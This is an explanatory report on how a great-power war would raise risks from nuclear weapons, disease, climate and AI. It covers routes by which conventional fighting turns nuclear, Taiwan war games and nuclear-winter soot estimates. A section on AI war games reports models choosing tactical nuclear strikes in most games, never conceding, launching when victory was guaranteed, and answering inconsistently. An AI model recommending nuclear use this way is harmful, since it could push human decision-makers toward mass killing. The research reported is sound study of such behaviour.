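# How great-power war alters catastrophic risk from nuclear weapons, disease, climate change and AI

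## What a great-power war is and how it can change other risks

A great-power war is direct, sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more great powers, which are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. The two world wars are the usual examples. The second killed about 66 million people, around 3% of the world's population, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by Stephen Clare for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Nuclear weapons, larger economies and newer military technology could make another such war even deadlier. It could also change the odds of other disasters, such as a pandemic that starts in a weapons laboratory or a failure to control advanced AI.

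There is no official list of great powers. Clare's *Great power conflict report* for Founders Pledge, a group that advises philanthropists, names four for this century: the United States, China, Russia and India. The United States and China clearly qualify. Russia has an economy only about a fifth the size of America's, but it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and has shown that it will use force beyond its borders. India qualifies largely because of its expected growth.

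Jack Levy's *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (1994) identifies great powers by their high military capability, ability to project force abroad, large role in international politics and recognition as great powers by other states. It counts a conflict only if there was a great power on each side and battle deaths averaged at least 1,000 a year. The deadly border skirmishes between China and India in 2020–21 would be far too small to qualify, though both states have nuclear weapons. Great-power rivalry is hostile competition short of direct fighting, including arms races and support for opposite sides in other wars.

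Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, counted three great-power wars in the twentieth century and "arguably" none since 1945, the longest such peace in 500 years. The possible exception is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other in the early 1950s. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, connects that war to a growing contest among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Levy excludes it because he does not class China as a great power at that date. Even if it is included, it was not a war between nuclear-armed great powers, since China first tested a bomb in 1964.

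### Why Ukraine and Iran are only partial analogues

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the war was still going on in early December 2026, when American, European and Ukrainian officials met to prepare for peace talks with Moscow (Fenbert 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). Other governments send Ukraine weapons, and Russia has looked to North Korea and Belarus for help, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called the conflict a proxy war with the United States and judged that it had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. He pointed to calls for a no-fly zone, which could have started a shooting war between American and Russian forces as soon as someone violated it. The two forces did not go to war, and Russia remains the only great power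 whose army is fighting.

The great power in the other war is the United States, which, together with Israel, attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 (Infokava, *Iran in Doha*, 2026). A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not settle the conflict. At the start of December, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz, with mines in the water and an American blockade of Iranian ports. Iran is far weaker than the United States and has no known nuclear weapons.

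Both wars are useful evidence about what happens to agreements and dangerous materials when a great power fights. Iran, for example, has said that it will not readmit nuclear inspectors while the war lasts, and a European official told Khaleej Times (*Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, 2026) that the country now has every incentive to run a secret nuclear programme. The two wars are much weaker evidence about a war in which the soldiers of two nuclear-armed states are killing each other. Great powers have kept meeting throughout the war in Ukraine, and LBC mentions talks alongside China at which Donald Trump called Vladimir Putin a friend. A direct war would probably end much of this contact.

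### Catastrophes, existential catastrophes and risk factors

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously damages human well-being on a global scale. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, sets the threshold at the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, but acknowledges that this figure is arbitrary and that other researchers prefer 25%. World War II, the deadliest war on record, killed 3% and would not count under either threshold. The broader definition, without a numerical threshold, is therefore more useful for studying the effects of war.

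An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt over two centuries, though it would be worse than anything in history. A world government that nobody could ever remove might be existential even if it took power without bloodshed. Philosophers disagree about the details of the definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or of expected value, and whether to judge it by the prospects beforehand or by how things turn out. The choice matters most for classifying a huge war, because the survivors' chances of recovery might stay unclear for generations.

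An asteroid could destroy humanity by itself, which makes it a risk in the ordinary sense. A risk factor is anything that raises the chance of other catastrophes, whether or not it could cause one alone. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls the opposite, something that lowers that chance, a security factor. Great-power war is both a risk and a risk factor, because it could destroy humanity directly and could also make other threats worse.

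Ord explained how to measure the second effect in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He asked how far total existential risk would fall if there were no chance of great-power war over the coming century. If total risk is R with that chance and R₀ without it, war's share is (R − R₀)/R. Ord guessed that this share was about a tenth. He put total risk at one in six, so removing the chance of war would lower it by about 1.7 percentage points, to 15%. His estimate was a personal judgement, not based on a model, but it let him compare war with asteroids on the same scale, and he judged that war contributed far more risk.

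Ord expected the button's benefits to come from more international cooperation and less building of weapons. Governments would make these changes only if they knew that war had been ruled out, so a button that prevented war in secret would leave the arms races running. His estimate of a tenth therefore seems to include the risk from fear of war as well as from the fighting, and he did mention the Cold War as a "cold example" of what he had in mind.

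The shares of risk attributed to different factors need not add up to 100%. Suppose a hypothetical world has a total risk of 10%, of which 6 percentage points come from disasters that require both a war and a reckless weapons programme, 2 from war alone and 2 from the programme alone. Abolishing war would remove 8 points, or 80% of the risk, and so would abolishing the programme. The two shares add up to 160% because each assumes that the other factor is still present. Once one factor is gone, abolishing the other removes only the remaining 2 points. The shares can also add up to less than 100%, because removing one cause does not reduce the risk if another would bring about the same disaster on its own.

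Ord worried that people would be tempted to use his concept of a risk factor to relabel their favourite causes as risk reduction. Better education, like many other things people already value, probably lowers existential risk a little. Calling war a risk factor is informative only with an explanation of how war raises risk, and preferably a rough idea of how much.

### Four channels, each of which can run backwards

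War raises other risks most plainly when states use weapons they would otherwise have kept in storage. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in 1945, less than a month after the first test. Many of today's warheads are at least ten times as powerful. Fear of such weapons also holds states back. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain, and some researchers credit nuclear deterrence with the long peace since 1945. However, 80,000 Hours points out that nuclear arsenals may make large wars rarer while making small ones seem safer to fight, which leaves the net effect on risk uncertain.

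Governments at war also rush technology. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was overseeing the first reactor. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, feared for a time that a nuclear explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans. They thought it unlikely and went ahead, apparently without anyone telling the President, as Wiblin and colleagues recount. The same urgency could lead governments to fund protection. Ord singles out genetic sequencing that can detect unknown germs, and cleaner indoor air, as technologies that help defence rather than offence. A government that fears a biological attack has a reason to buy both.

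A third way war can change other risks is by reducing cooperation between countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. A bad enough scare can instead increase cooperation. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev found communication dangerously slow during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and their governments then set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Such goodwill may not last. Ord concluded from Covid-19 that people unite against a common threat for a few months before old divisions return.

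War also makes societies less able to respond to the next shock. Stauffer and colleagues list displaced populations, ruined infrastructure and disrupted health care among war's effects. They describe war as a hazard that also increases vulnerability, meaning the conditions that make people more susceptible to other hazards. They surveyed disaster specialists about which hazards could grow into a global catastrophe, and all 26 who gave a view on international armed conflict said that it could. Respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods. The survey measured agreement in a small group, so it can't show how likely such an escalation is.

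Ord is sceptical of arguments that one disaster would leave the world open to another. Speaking about climate change, he told Wiblin and colleagues that two independent one-in-a-hundred events coincide only once in ten thousand, so the argument needs some correlation between them. War could link disasters more easily than climate change, since the same war could wreck hospitals and release a pathogen. But emergencies can also mobilise capacity. Ord notes that several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. A country on a war footing could use its money, factories and legal powers against an epidemic, if its leaders choose to and its factories survive.

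### Before, during and after the fighting

These channels can operate while states expect a war, while they fight it, and after it ends. Expecting a war can do harm even if none follows. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing germ weapons for decades, and accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people.

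Tension also made ordinary mistakes more dangerous. On 27 October 1962, during the missile crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace after the northern lights near the North Pole hid the stars from its pilot. Soviet fighters set out to intercept it, and American F-102s with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot corrected his course before they met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation, which he might not have asked at a calmer time. The rivalry also did some good, since the same decades produced the hotline and the Biological Weapons Convention, but preparing for a war that never came created new ways for a disaster to start.

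During the fighting, all four channels can work at once, and leaders have less time to think. The aftermath depends heavily on how much survives. The United States spent about $150 billion in inflation-adjusted money on rebuilding western Europe after World War II, and a much larger war would leave fewer intact economies to fund a similar effort. The aftermath also depends on who wins. The Allied victory led to international institutions with liberal aims, which an Axis victory would not have done.

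Clare's 80,000 Hours profile uses three categories, in nearly the same order: tension that makes other dangers worse, a war that is itself an existential catastrophe, and a war that reshapes institutions and the balance of power. The second category is narrower than the fighting phase, because a war that stopped well short of threatening humanity could still push two governments into deploying unsafe technology while it lasted. Clare mentions such effects but doesn't give them a category. His report for Founders Pledge divides the subject into five pathways, which match the phases and channels roughly as follows.

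| Pathway in the Founders Pledge report | Main phase | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes that global cooperation would otherwise have mitigated | Expectation | Cooperation is lost |
| Technological disaster | Expectation and fighting | Technology is rushed |
| Nuclear war | Fighting | Weapons are used |
| Totalitarian lock-in | Aftermath | None of the four |
| War followed by further disasters | Aftermath | Capacity to respond is weakened |

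Totalitarian lock-in, in which a regime becomes impossible to remove, does not fit the channels because it depends on who wins the war. It needs separate treatment as a danger of the aftermath. Clare attributed most of the long-term risk to the first two rows, neither of which requires any fighting, but he based that ranking on subjective probabilities he assigned to each step.

### How little history there is to go on

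No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war. During the world wars, only one country had nuclear weapons, and only in the last weeks of the second. Larger datasets of wars do not help much. The standard one begins in 1816, and 80,000 Hours doubts that we can learn much about modern wars from those fought with cannons and horses. The Cold War powers had nuclear weapons but did not fight each other directly. The Cold War is also a single case, and historians can study it only because it ended without a nuclear war, so its near misses may look less dangerous than they were.

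Someone judging from the war in Ukraine could underestimate or overestimate the danger of a direct war between great powers. A direct war would probably do more damage to cooperation, but leaders who faced another large nuclear arsenal might also behave more cautiously than Russia has towards a neighbour without one.

Past cases can also give no sign of a mechanism. Nuclear weapons had existed for nearly four decades before scientists proposed, in 1982 and 1983, that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the scientists arrived at this idea partly by thinking about dust storms on Mars.

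## How a conventional war between nuclear powers can turn nuclear

In peacetime, nuclear deterrence depends on two conditions. Enough of a state's weapons must be able to survive a surprise attack for it to hit back, which strategists call a secure second strike, and its rival must believe that it would hit back. Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that a few surviving weapons are enough because even those would do unbearable damage. While both conditions hold, neither side can gain by attacking first, and both have time to check what is happening before they act.

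A government can credibly threaten to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, but a threat to start a nuclear war for an ally is harder to believe because carrying it out would put those cities at risk. The economist Thomas Schelling thought such threats could still work if heavy fighting made an unintended nuclear war likely enough to frighten everyone. On this view, the danger that both governments will lose control of events helps deter an attacker.

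Conventional fighting weakens nuclear deterrence. Conventional missiles can destroy nuclear launchers, or the radars and radio links that a government needs to order retaliation, so leaders become less sure that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Threats also become harder to interpret, because one side has probably already done something the other warned against, and each must guess which warnings still stand. Doing nothing preserves the status quo in peacetime, but it may mean defeat for a government that is losing a war.

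Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can turn a conventional war nuclear in four ways. A losing side may deliberately use a few nuclear weapons. A government may launch its nuclear weapons because it fears losing them. Conventional strikes may damage systems that nuclear forces also use. A false alarm or an unauthorised act may start a nuclear exchange that no leader wanted.

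### Limited use by a losing side

A government that expects to fall if it loses the war may use a few nuclear weapons, either to destroy the forces that are beating it or to shock the enemy into a settlement. Analysts call this "gambling for resurrection". The enemy could retaliate, but the losing government is betting that the enemy won't want to risk its own cities.

A simple calculation illustrates when a losing leader might bet that using nuclear weapons will make the enemy back down. Let D be the harm to the leader from defeat, N the harm from nuclear retaliation, and p the probability that the enemy backs down, and suppose that a successful bet does the leader no harm. The expected harm from using the weapons is then (1 − p)N, which is less than D when p is greater than 1 − D/N. If defeat would be a tenth as bad as retaliation, the leader has to be more than 90% sure that the enemy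 will back down. If it would be four-fifths as bad, because the leader expects to lose power and perhaps be killed, the threshold falls to 20%. A peace offer that the leader could survive reduces D and makes the bet less tempting.

American officials feared a bet of this kind in autumn 2022, when Russian forces had collapsed in north-eastern Ukraine and Ukrainian troops were advancing on the southern city of Kherson. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* summarises the journalist Bob Woodward's account that a late-September intelligence assessment raised the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use from 5–10% to 50%. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, quotes a narrower version from Woodward, a 50% chance if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. The condition matters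 because if encirclement had, say, a one-in-five chance, this path would have contributed only ten percentage points to the overall risk.

The intelligence was also less certain than a single number suggests. In mid-October a report circulated in Washington that senior Russian officers had discussed using a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon. Putin took no part in the conversations, and American officials saw no sign that Russia was moving weapons into place, according to Star-Advertiser's *U.S.: Russian military leaders discussed nuclear weapons use*. Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen's *US officials divided over new intelligence suggesting Russian military discussed scenarios* reports that the assessment was not high-confidence and that some officials thought it might have taken the conversations out of context. The lack of visible preparations was only weak reassurance, because a senior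 official quoted in ABC17 News' *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* was not certain that Washington would have noticed preparations for a very small strike.

Russia also accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. *Six Days in October*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, treats the uncertainty about Moscow's intentions as typical of nuclear crises. Biden warned Putin of "catastrophic consequences", and senior American officials contacted their Russian counterparts. In November Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson across the Dnieper before they were encircled, so the defeat that officials expected to trigger nuclear use did not occur. It is therefore unclear whether the warnings deterred Putin or he never meant to use nuclear weapons.

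Military planners still take this route seriously. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), a war game by CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses a scenario in which Russia invades a Baltic state, starts to lose and uses nuclear weapons on a limited scale to avoid defeat. Meanwhile, North Korea makes deadly conventional attacks that grow into a crisis on the Korean peninsula, and eventually uses biological weapons in secret and sets off a nuclear explosion as a warning. The organisers wrote these events into the scenario, so the game is evidence of what planners worry about but only weak evidence of how likely such events are.

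### Fear of losing the arsenal

A government can also use nuclear weapons first because it thinks it is about to lose them. Suppose one side's conventional strikes are destroying the other's nuclear launchers. If the weaker side waits, it may have too little left to retaliate, so its leaders consider firing while they can. The stronger side can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack the remaining launchers even sooner. Strategists call this crisis instability, and it can arise whenever leaders fear being disarmed, even if neither side could actually disarm the other.

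Submarines and mobile missiles reduce the fear of a disarming strike because they are hard to find. China has mobile intercontinental missiles, and Matthew Cancian doubts that the United States could destroy them all, even after a large build-up. China is also enlarging its arsenal, which American officials expected to grow from about 500 warheads in 2023 to 1,000 by 2030. This should make its leaders less afraid of such a strike, but it also gives them more ways to use nuclear weapons on a small scale. The Center for a New American Security (2023) ran two exercises about Taiwan and found that a larger and more varied arsenal allowed the China teams to make nuclear threats from the start of the war.

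A country can also protect its missiles by launching under attack, which means firing them before the incoming warheads land. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, wrote that China appeared to be considering this, more probably as a temporary measure in a crisis than as a routine. The policy depends on a working early-warning system, which an enemy may have other reasons to attack.

### Conventional strikes on shared systems

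Entanglement is the overlap between nuclear forces and conventional warfare, especially where the same satellites, radars and communication links serve both. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites watched only for nuclear missiles. They now also help missile defences intercept conventional ones, according to The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, which quotes James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment. An enemy that wants its conventional missiles to get through therefore has a reason to blind a satellite that the United States also needs to detect a nuclear attack.

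A conventional attack can hit command systems that also serve nuclear forces. Acton calls this an incidental attack and gives four reasons why the danger has grown. Conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons have become better at reaching command systems, and more of these systems now serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States cut back-up systems after the Cold War to save money. American, Chinese and Russian doctrines all envisage attacking an opponent's command systems. In the Baltic states, for example, NATO keeps limited forces and depends on reinforcements, so the United States would probably strike targets deep inside Russia to gain time. Stationing more troops in the Baltic states would provoke Russia but reduce the need for those strikes.

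An incidental attack can cause crisis instability, since a state that is losing its radars may fear losing its missiles too. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, adds two mechanisms. In "misinterpreted warning", the target mistakes an attack meant to win the conventional war for preparation for a nuclear strike. Even spying can have this effect, because software planted to steal data may look like software planted to disable a network. The "damage-limitation window" comes from American plans to destroy enemy nuclear forces before they can fire. If the United States began to lose the sensors it needs for this, its leaders might fear that they would soon lose the chance to do it. In a later preface, Acton says he expects such operations to fail against Russia or China, but worries that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not know how badly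 it would work.

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think in *Entanglement* that politicians and soldiers, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate. But the Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that the United States and other countries have struck systems with both nuclear and conventional uses without starting a nuclear war. It also suggests that entanglement could deter attacks, because an attacker who cannot tell which targets are nuclear may not strike any of them.

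The war in Ukraine seems to support the sceptics. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radar sites in May 2024. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, they destroyed at least seven Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, and several Tu-22M3s. Russia had about 126 strategic bombers in all, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. According to a 2025 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russian nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States.

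That explanation also limits what the case can tell us about a war between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so nobody in Moscow could mistake a Ukrainian attack on a radar for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. An American attack on the same radar would be much more alarming. Even so, Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that after the radar attacks the United States had probably hinted to Ukraine that it should be careful with certain targets.

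India and Pakistan are a closer test because both have nuclear weapons, though Pakistan is not a great power. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged air, drone and missile attacks for four days. India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan signalled that the body in charge of its nuclear arsenal would meet, but its defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. A ceasefire followed the same day. Strikes near sensitive nuclear sites did not lead to nuclear use, but neither army was close to collapse and the fighting ended before either government faced defeat. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) still lists the rivalry as a high-risk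 case and notes that the two countries have opposing great-power patrons for the first time.

### False alarms and unauthorised acts

Whether an officer should believe a warning of nuclear attack depends on how likely an attack seemed before the warning. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after a warning equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the warning is during an attack than otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that this ratio is 1,000. If the chance that an attack is under way at any given moment in a calm period is 1 in 10 million, the warning raises it to about 1 in 10,000, so the officer should assume a fault. If the chance during a war between nuclear powers is 1 in 1,000, the same warning raises it to about 1 in 2.

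War also makes the warning signal less reliable, because conventional missiles, jamming and damaged radars all produce data that could look like a nuclear attack. If the likelihood ratio fell to 100, the wartime alarm would imply about a 9% chance of a nuclear attack, but an officer who trusted the sensor as much as in peacetime would still estimate one half. Even if one half were correct, it would not make launching wise. A government with a secure second strike can wait for the first explosion before retaliating, but one that fears for its arsenal may think it cannot wait. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when missiles and radars are also under attack, as is likely in a conventional war.

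In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. His reasoning would be much weaker in a war in which both sides expected limited nuclear strikes, because such a strike might involve about five missiles. Two months later, NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in its Able Archer exercise, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

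The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how subordinates can act without orders. American fighter pilots sent to protect a U-2 spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace were physically able to fire their nuclear missiles on their own. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a different U-2 without Moscow's approval. American ships were also dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, out of touch with Moscow, wanted to prepare the torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. These incidents happened while Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to avoid war. In an actual war, more units would have nuclear weapons ready, and fewer would have reliable contact with their governments.

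80,000 Hours notes that false alarms have become rarer as monitoring has improved, but expects pressure to use AI in nuclear warning and command because it can process data faster. A system that combined many sensors well could make an alarm stronger evidence of a real attack and give leaders more time. But it would have no data from real nuclear attacks to train on, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, which a great-power war would create.

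*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover only the final decision, so they don't prevent an AI model from estimating whether an alarm is real or drafting the options that a president sees.

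### War games over Taiwan

With so few real cases, researchers have turned to war games. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) describes what is probably the most detailed public series on this question. Mark Cancian and his colleagues at CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. They played it 15 times with 85 participants, including military, regional and nuclear specialists. The games varied in how freely American forces could strike the Chinese mainland and in China's nuclear posture. Players acted as military commanders who could recommend using nuclear weapons or negotiating, and then had to deal with the consequences.

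The invasion usually went well for China at first. Losses to its landing fleet then left its troops short of supplies, and in 12 of the 15 games the China team faced defeat between the third and fifth weeks. In seven of those games it used nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30, hoping to reverse a loss that it thought might bring down the Communist Party. The result depended on how the American team responded.

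| American response to Chinese nuclear use | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | China keeps an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China keeps an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked cities, or targets inside them | 3 | Global nuclear exchange |
| Attacked Chinese forces on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the pre-war position |

In a series of wargames, one American team used nuclear weapons first because it wrongly believed it was losing. American and Japanese forces typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week. The shock convinced two American teams that defeat was near, although the referees thought they would recover. A side can therefore take the risk of using nuclear weapons to avoid defeat even when it isn't in real trouble.

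The games gave little support to the other routes. Conventional attacks on China's mainland and nuclear systems did not lead to nuclear use. The size of the American arsenal made no difference, since teams that took the risk did so whether they expected retaliation from 300 weapons or 1,000. In one CNAS exercise, however, the China team responded to attacks on its mainland by hitting Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon. There have been too few games to settle whether such attacks lead to nuclear use. Cancian and colleagues recommended that the United States prepare settlements that would let Beijing back down without humiliation.

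War games are good at revealing choices and sequences that planners had not considered. Matthew Cancian, who helped to design the CSIS series, says that the escalation to global nuclear war surprised even the organisers. But war games cannot show how likely nuclear use is. The players in this series were commanders rather than political leaders, and members of the American intelligence community played China. The combat model also tended to put the Chinese side in a losing position, which makes gambling look attractive. I would be slower to accept the negative result on entanglement.

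Players in a tabletop wargame do not actually lose contact with their missiles or see their radars fail, which are the experiences thought to make leaders misread an attack.

Cancian and Heginbotham report in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* that a U.S. Defense Department grant paid for their research.

### Games played by AI models

AI models can play far more war games than people can, and their choices matter in themselves if governments use them as advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.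 The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software replaced 5–15% of nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones, and only the side whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, the exception being a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option that the game's accident rule escalated to all-out war. Deadlines also seemed to make nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, though the two kinds of game also had different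 scenarios.

The rules help to explain these results. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a side won outright once it had gained enough. One of the fictional leaders was also described as a risk-taker prone to dramatic gestures. A model playing to win therefore had good reasons to escalate, and it lacked the reasons for restraint that come from having a population to protect.

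*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models with an even stronger incentive to launch. The models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last round of a board game in which launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Five models launched in most runs, whatever the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices varied more with language. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a separate test, with the country already winning and the prompt in English, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

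Jensen and colleagues gave eight AI models multiple-choice questions about 76 crises in which real countries had to make a decision, and asked each question five times. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. This combined share averaged 31% when the models were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States.

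All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition of Touchent's study, used tactical weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's, and almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the study by Jensen and colleagues. A rate per game is not directly comparable with a rate per answer, but differences this large suggest that the set-up matters more than any fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons. The studies therefore can't show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, and newer models may behave differently.

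The models' inconsistency is itself a reason to be cautious about using them as advisers, because an official who asked a question only once would not see that the answer can change. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions that Jensen and colleagues asked, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, held an exercise on Taiwan and then had GPT-5.1 simulate each version of the scenario 100 times. The model's inputs included data from the exercise, and the researchers set the conditions for first nuclear use. The simulations can show what follows from those choices, but repeating them does not remove the assumptions behind them, so they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence about a war.

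### Could nuclear weapons keep the war limited?

The case for optimism is that leaders on both sides know how bad the worst outcome would be and have strong reasons to stop short of it. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, all without using nuclear weapons. Leaders might remain cautious even after nuclear weapons are used. The Heritage Foundation concluded from its exercise that the two sides could keep nuclear escalation over Taiwan below a large-scale strategic exchange. In the CSIS games, four of the seven Chinese decisions to use nuclear weapons did not lead to a global nuclear war.

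A "limited" nuclear war can still be catastrophic. Two of the 15 CSIS games included a large American nuclear attack on China's nuclear forces. In both, China used its surviving mobile missiles to destroy several American cities and ended the war on favourable terms. The Heritage Foundation warned that a regional nuclear war could be long and indecisive, which would leave more time for false alarms and attacks on command systems.

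The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks because, as Payne notes, it contains only crises that ended without nuclear use, and the border wars were small. None of those wars threatened a nuclear-armed government with a defeat it might not survive, the situation that most often led to nuclear use in the CSIS games. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War's proxy wars stayed contained because the two sides could communicate directly, had hours to make decisions and recognised the same red lines. A direct war would strain all three conditions.

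Nobody can know whether forecasts of nuclear escalation are accurate, because checking them would take a large number of nuclear uses and near misses, as the Carnegie Endowment study notes. Leaders still act on such forecasts, as the Biden administration did in 2022 when the estimated risk reached 50%.

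## What a nuclear war would do to climate, food and recovery

Nuclear explosions over cities could cause famine in countries that had no part in the war. City fires produce soot, and if enough of it reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it would block sunlight for years, cool the land and ruin harvests. Scientists call the severe form of this nuclear winter. The effect on climate depends heavily on the targets. A dozen warheads used against ships and airfields would start few large fires, so the first nuclear strikes in a war over Taiwan might barely affect the climate.

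### From explosions to soot

In 2021 the US Congress authorised a review of research on nuclear war's environmental effects, excluding radioactive fallout, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces the consequences of nuclear war from the explosions to the effects on society. Its committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate deaths. It concluded that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about the fires the explosions would start and how people would behave afterwards.

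The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly the area burned multiplied by the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the share of burned fuel that becomes soot, and the share of soot that rises that high. Suppose fires burn 1,000 square kilometres of city with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If all the fuel burns, 2% of it becomes soot and half the soot reaches the stratosphere, the total is 1 million tonnes. With a tenth of the fuel and only 10% of the soot reaching the stratosphere, the total is 20,000 tonnes, one-fiftieth as much.

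Nobody has good maps of how much burnable material modern cities contain, and a blast can bury that material under rubble as well as ignite it. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, yet its fire covered only about a quarter as much area. The National Academies mention scarce fuel, firebreaks and sheltering hills as possible reasons.

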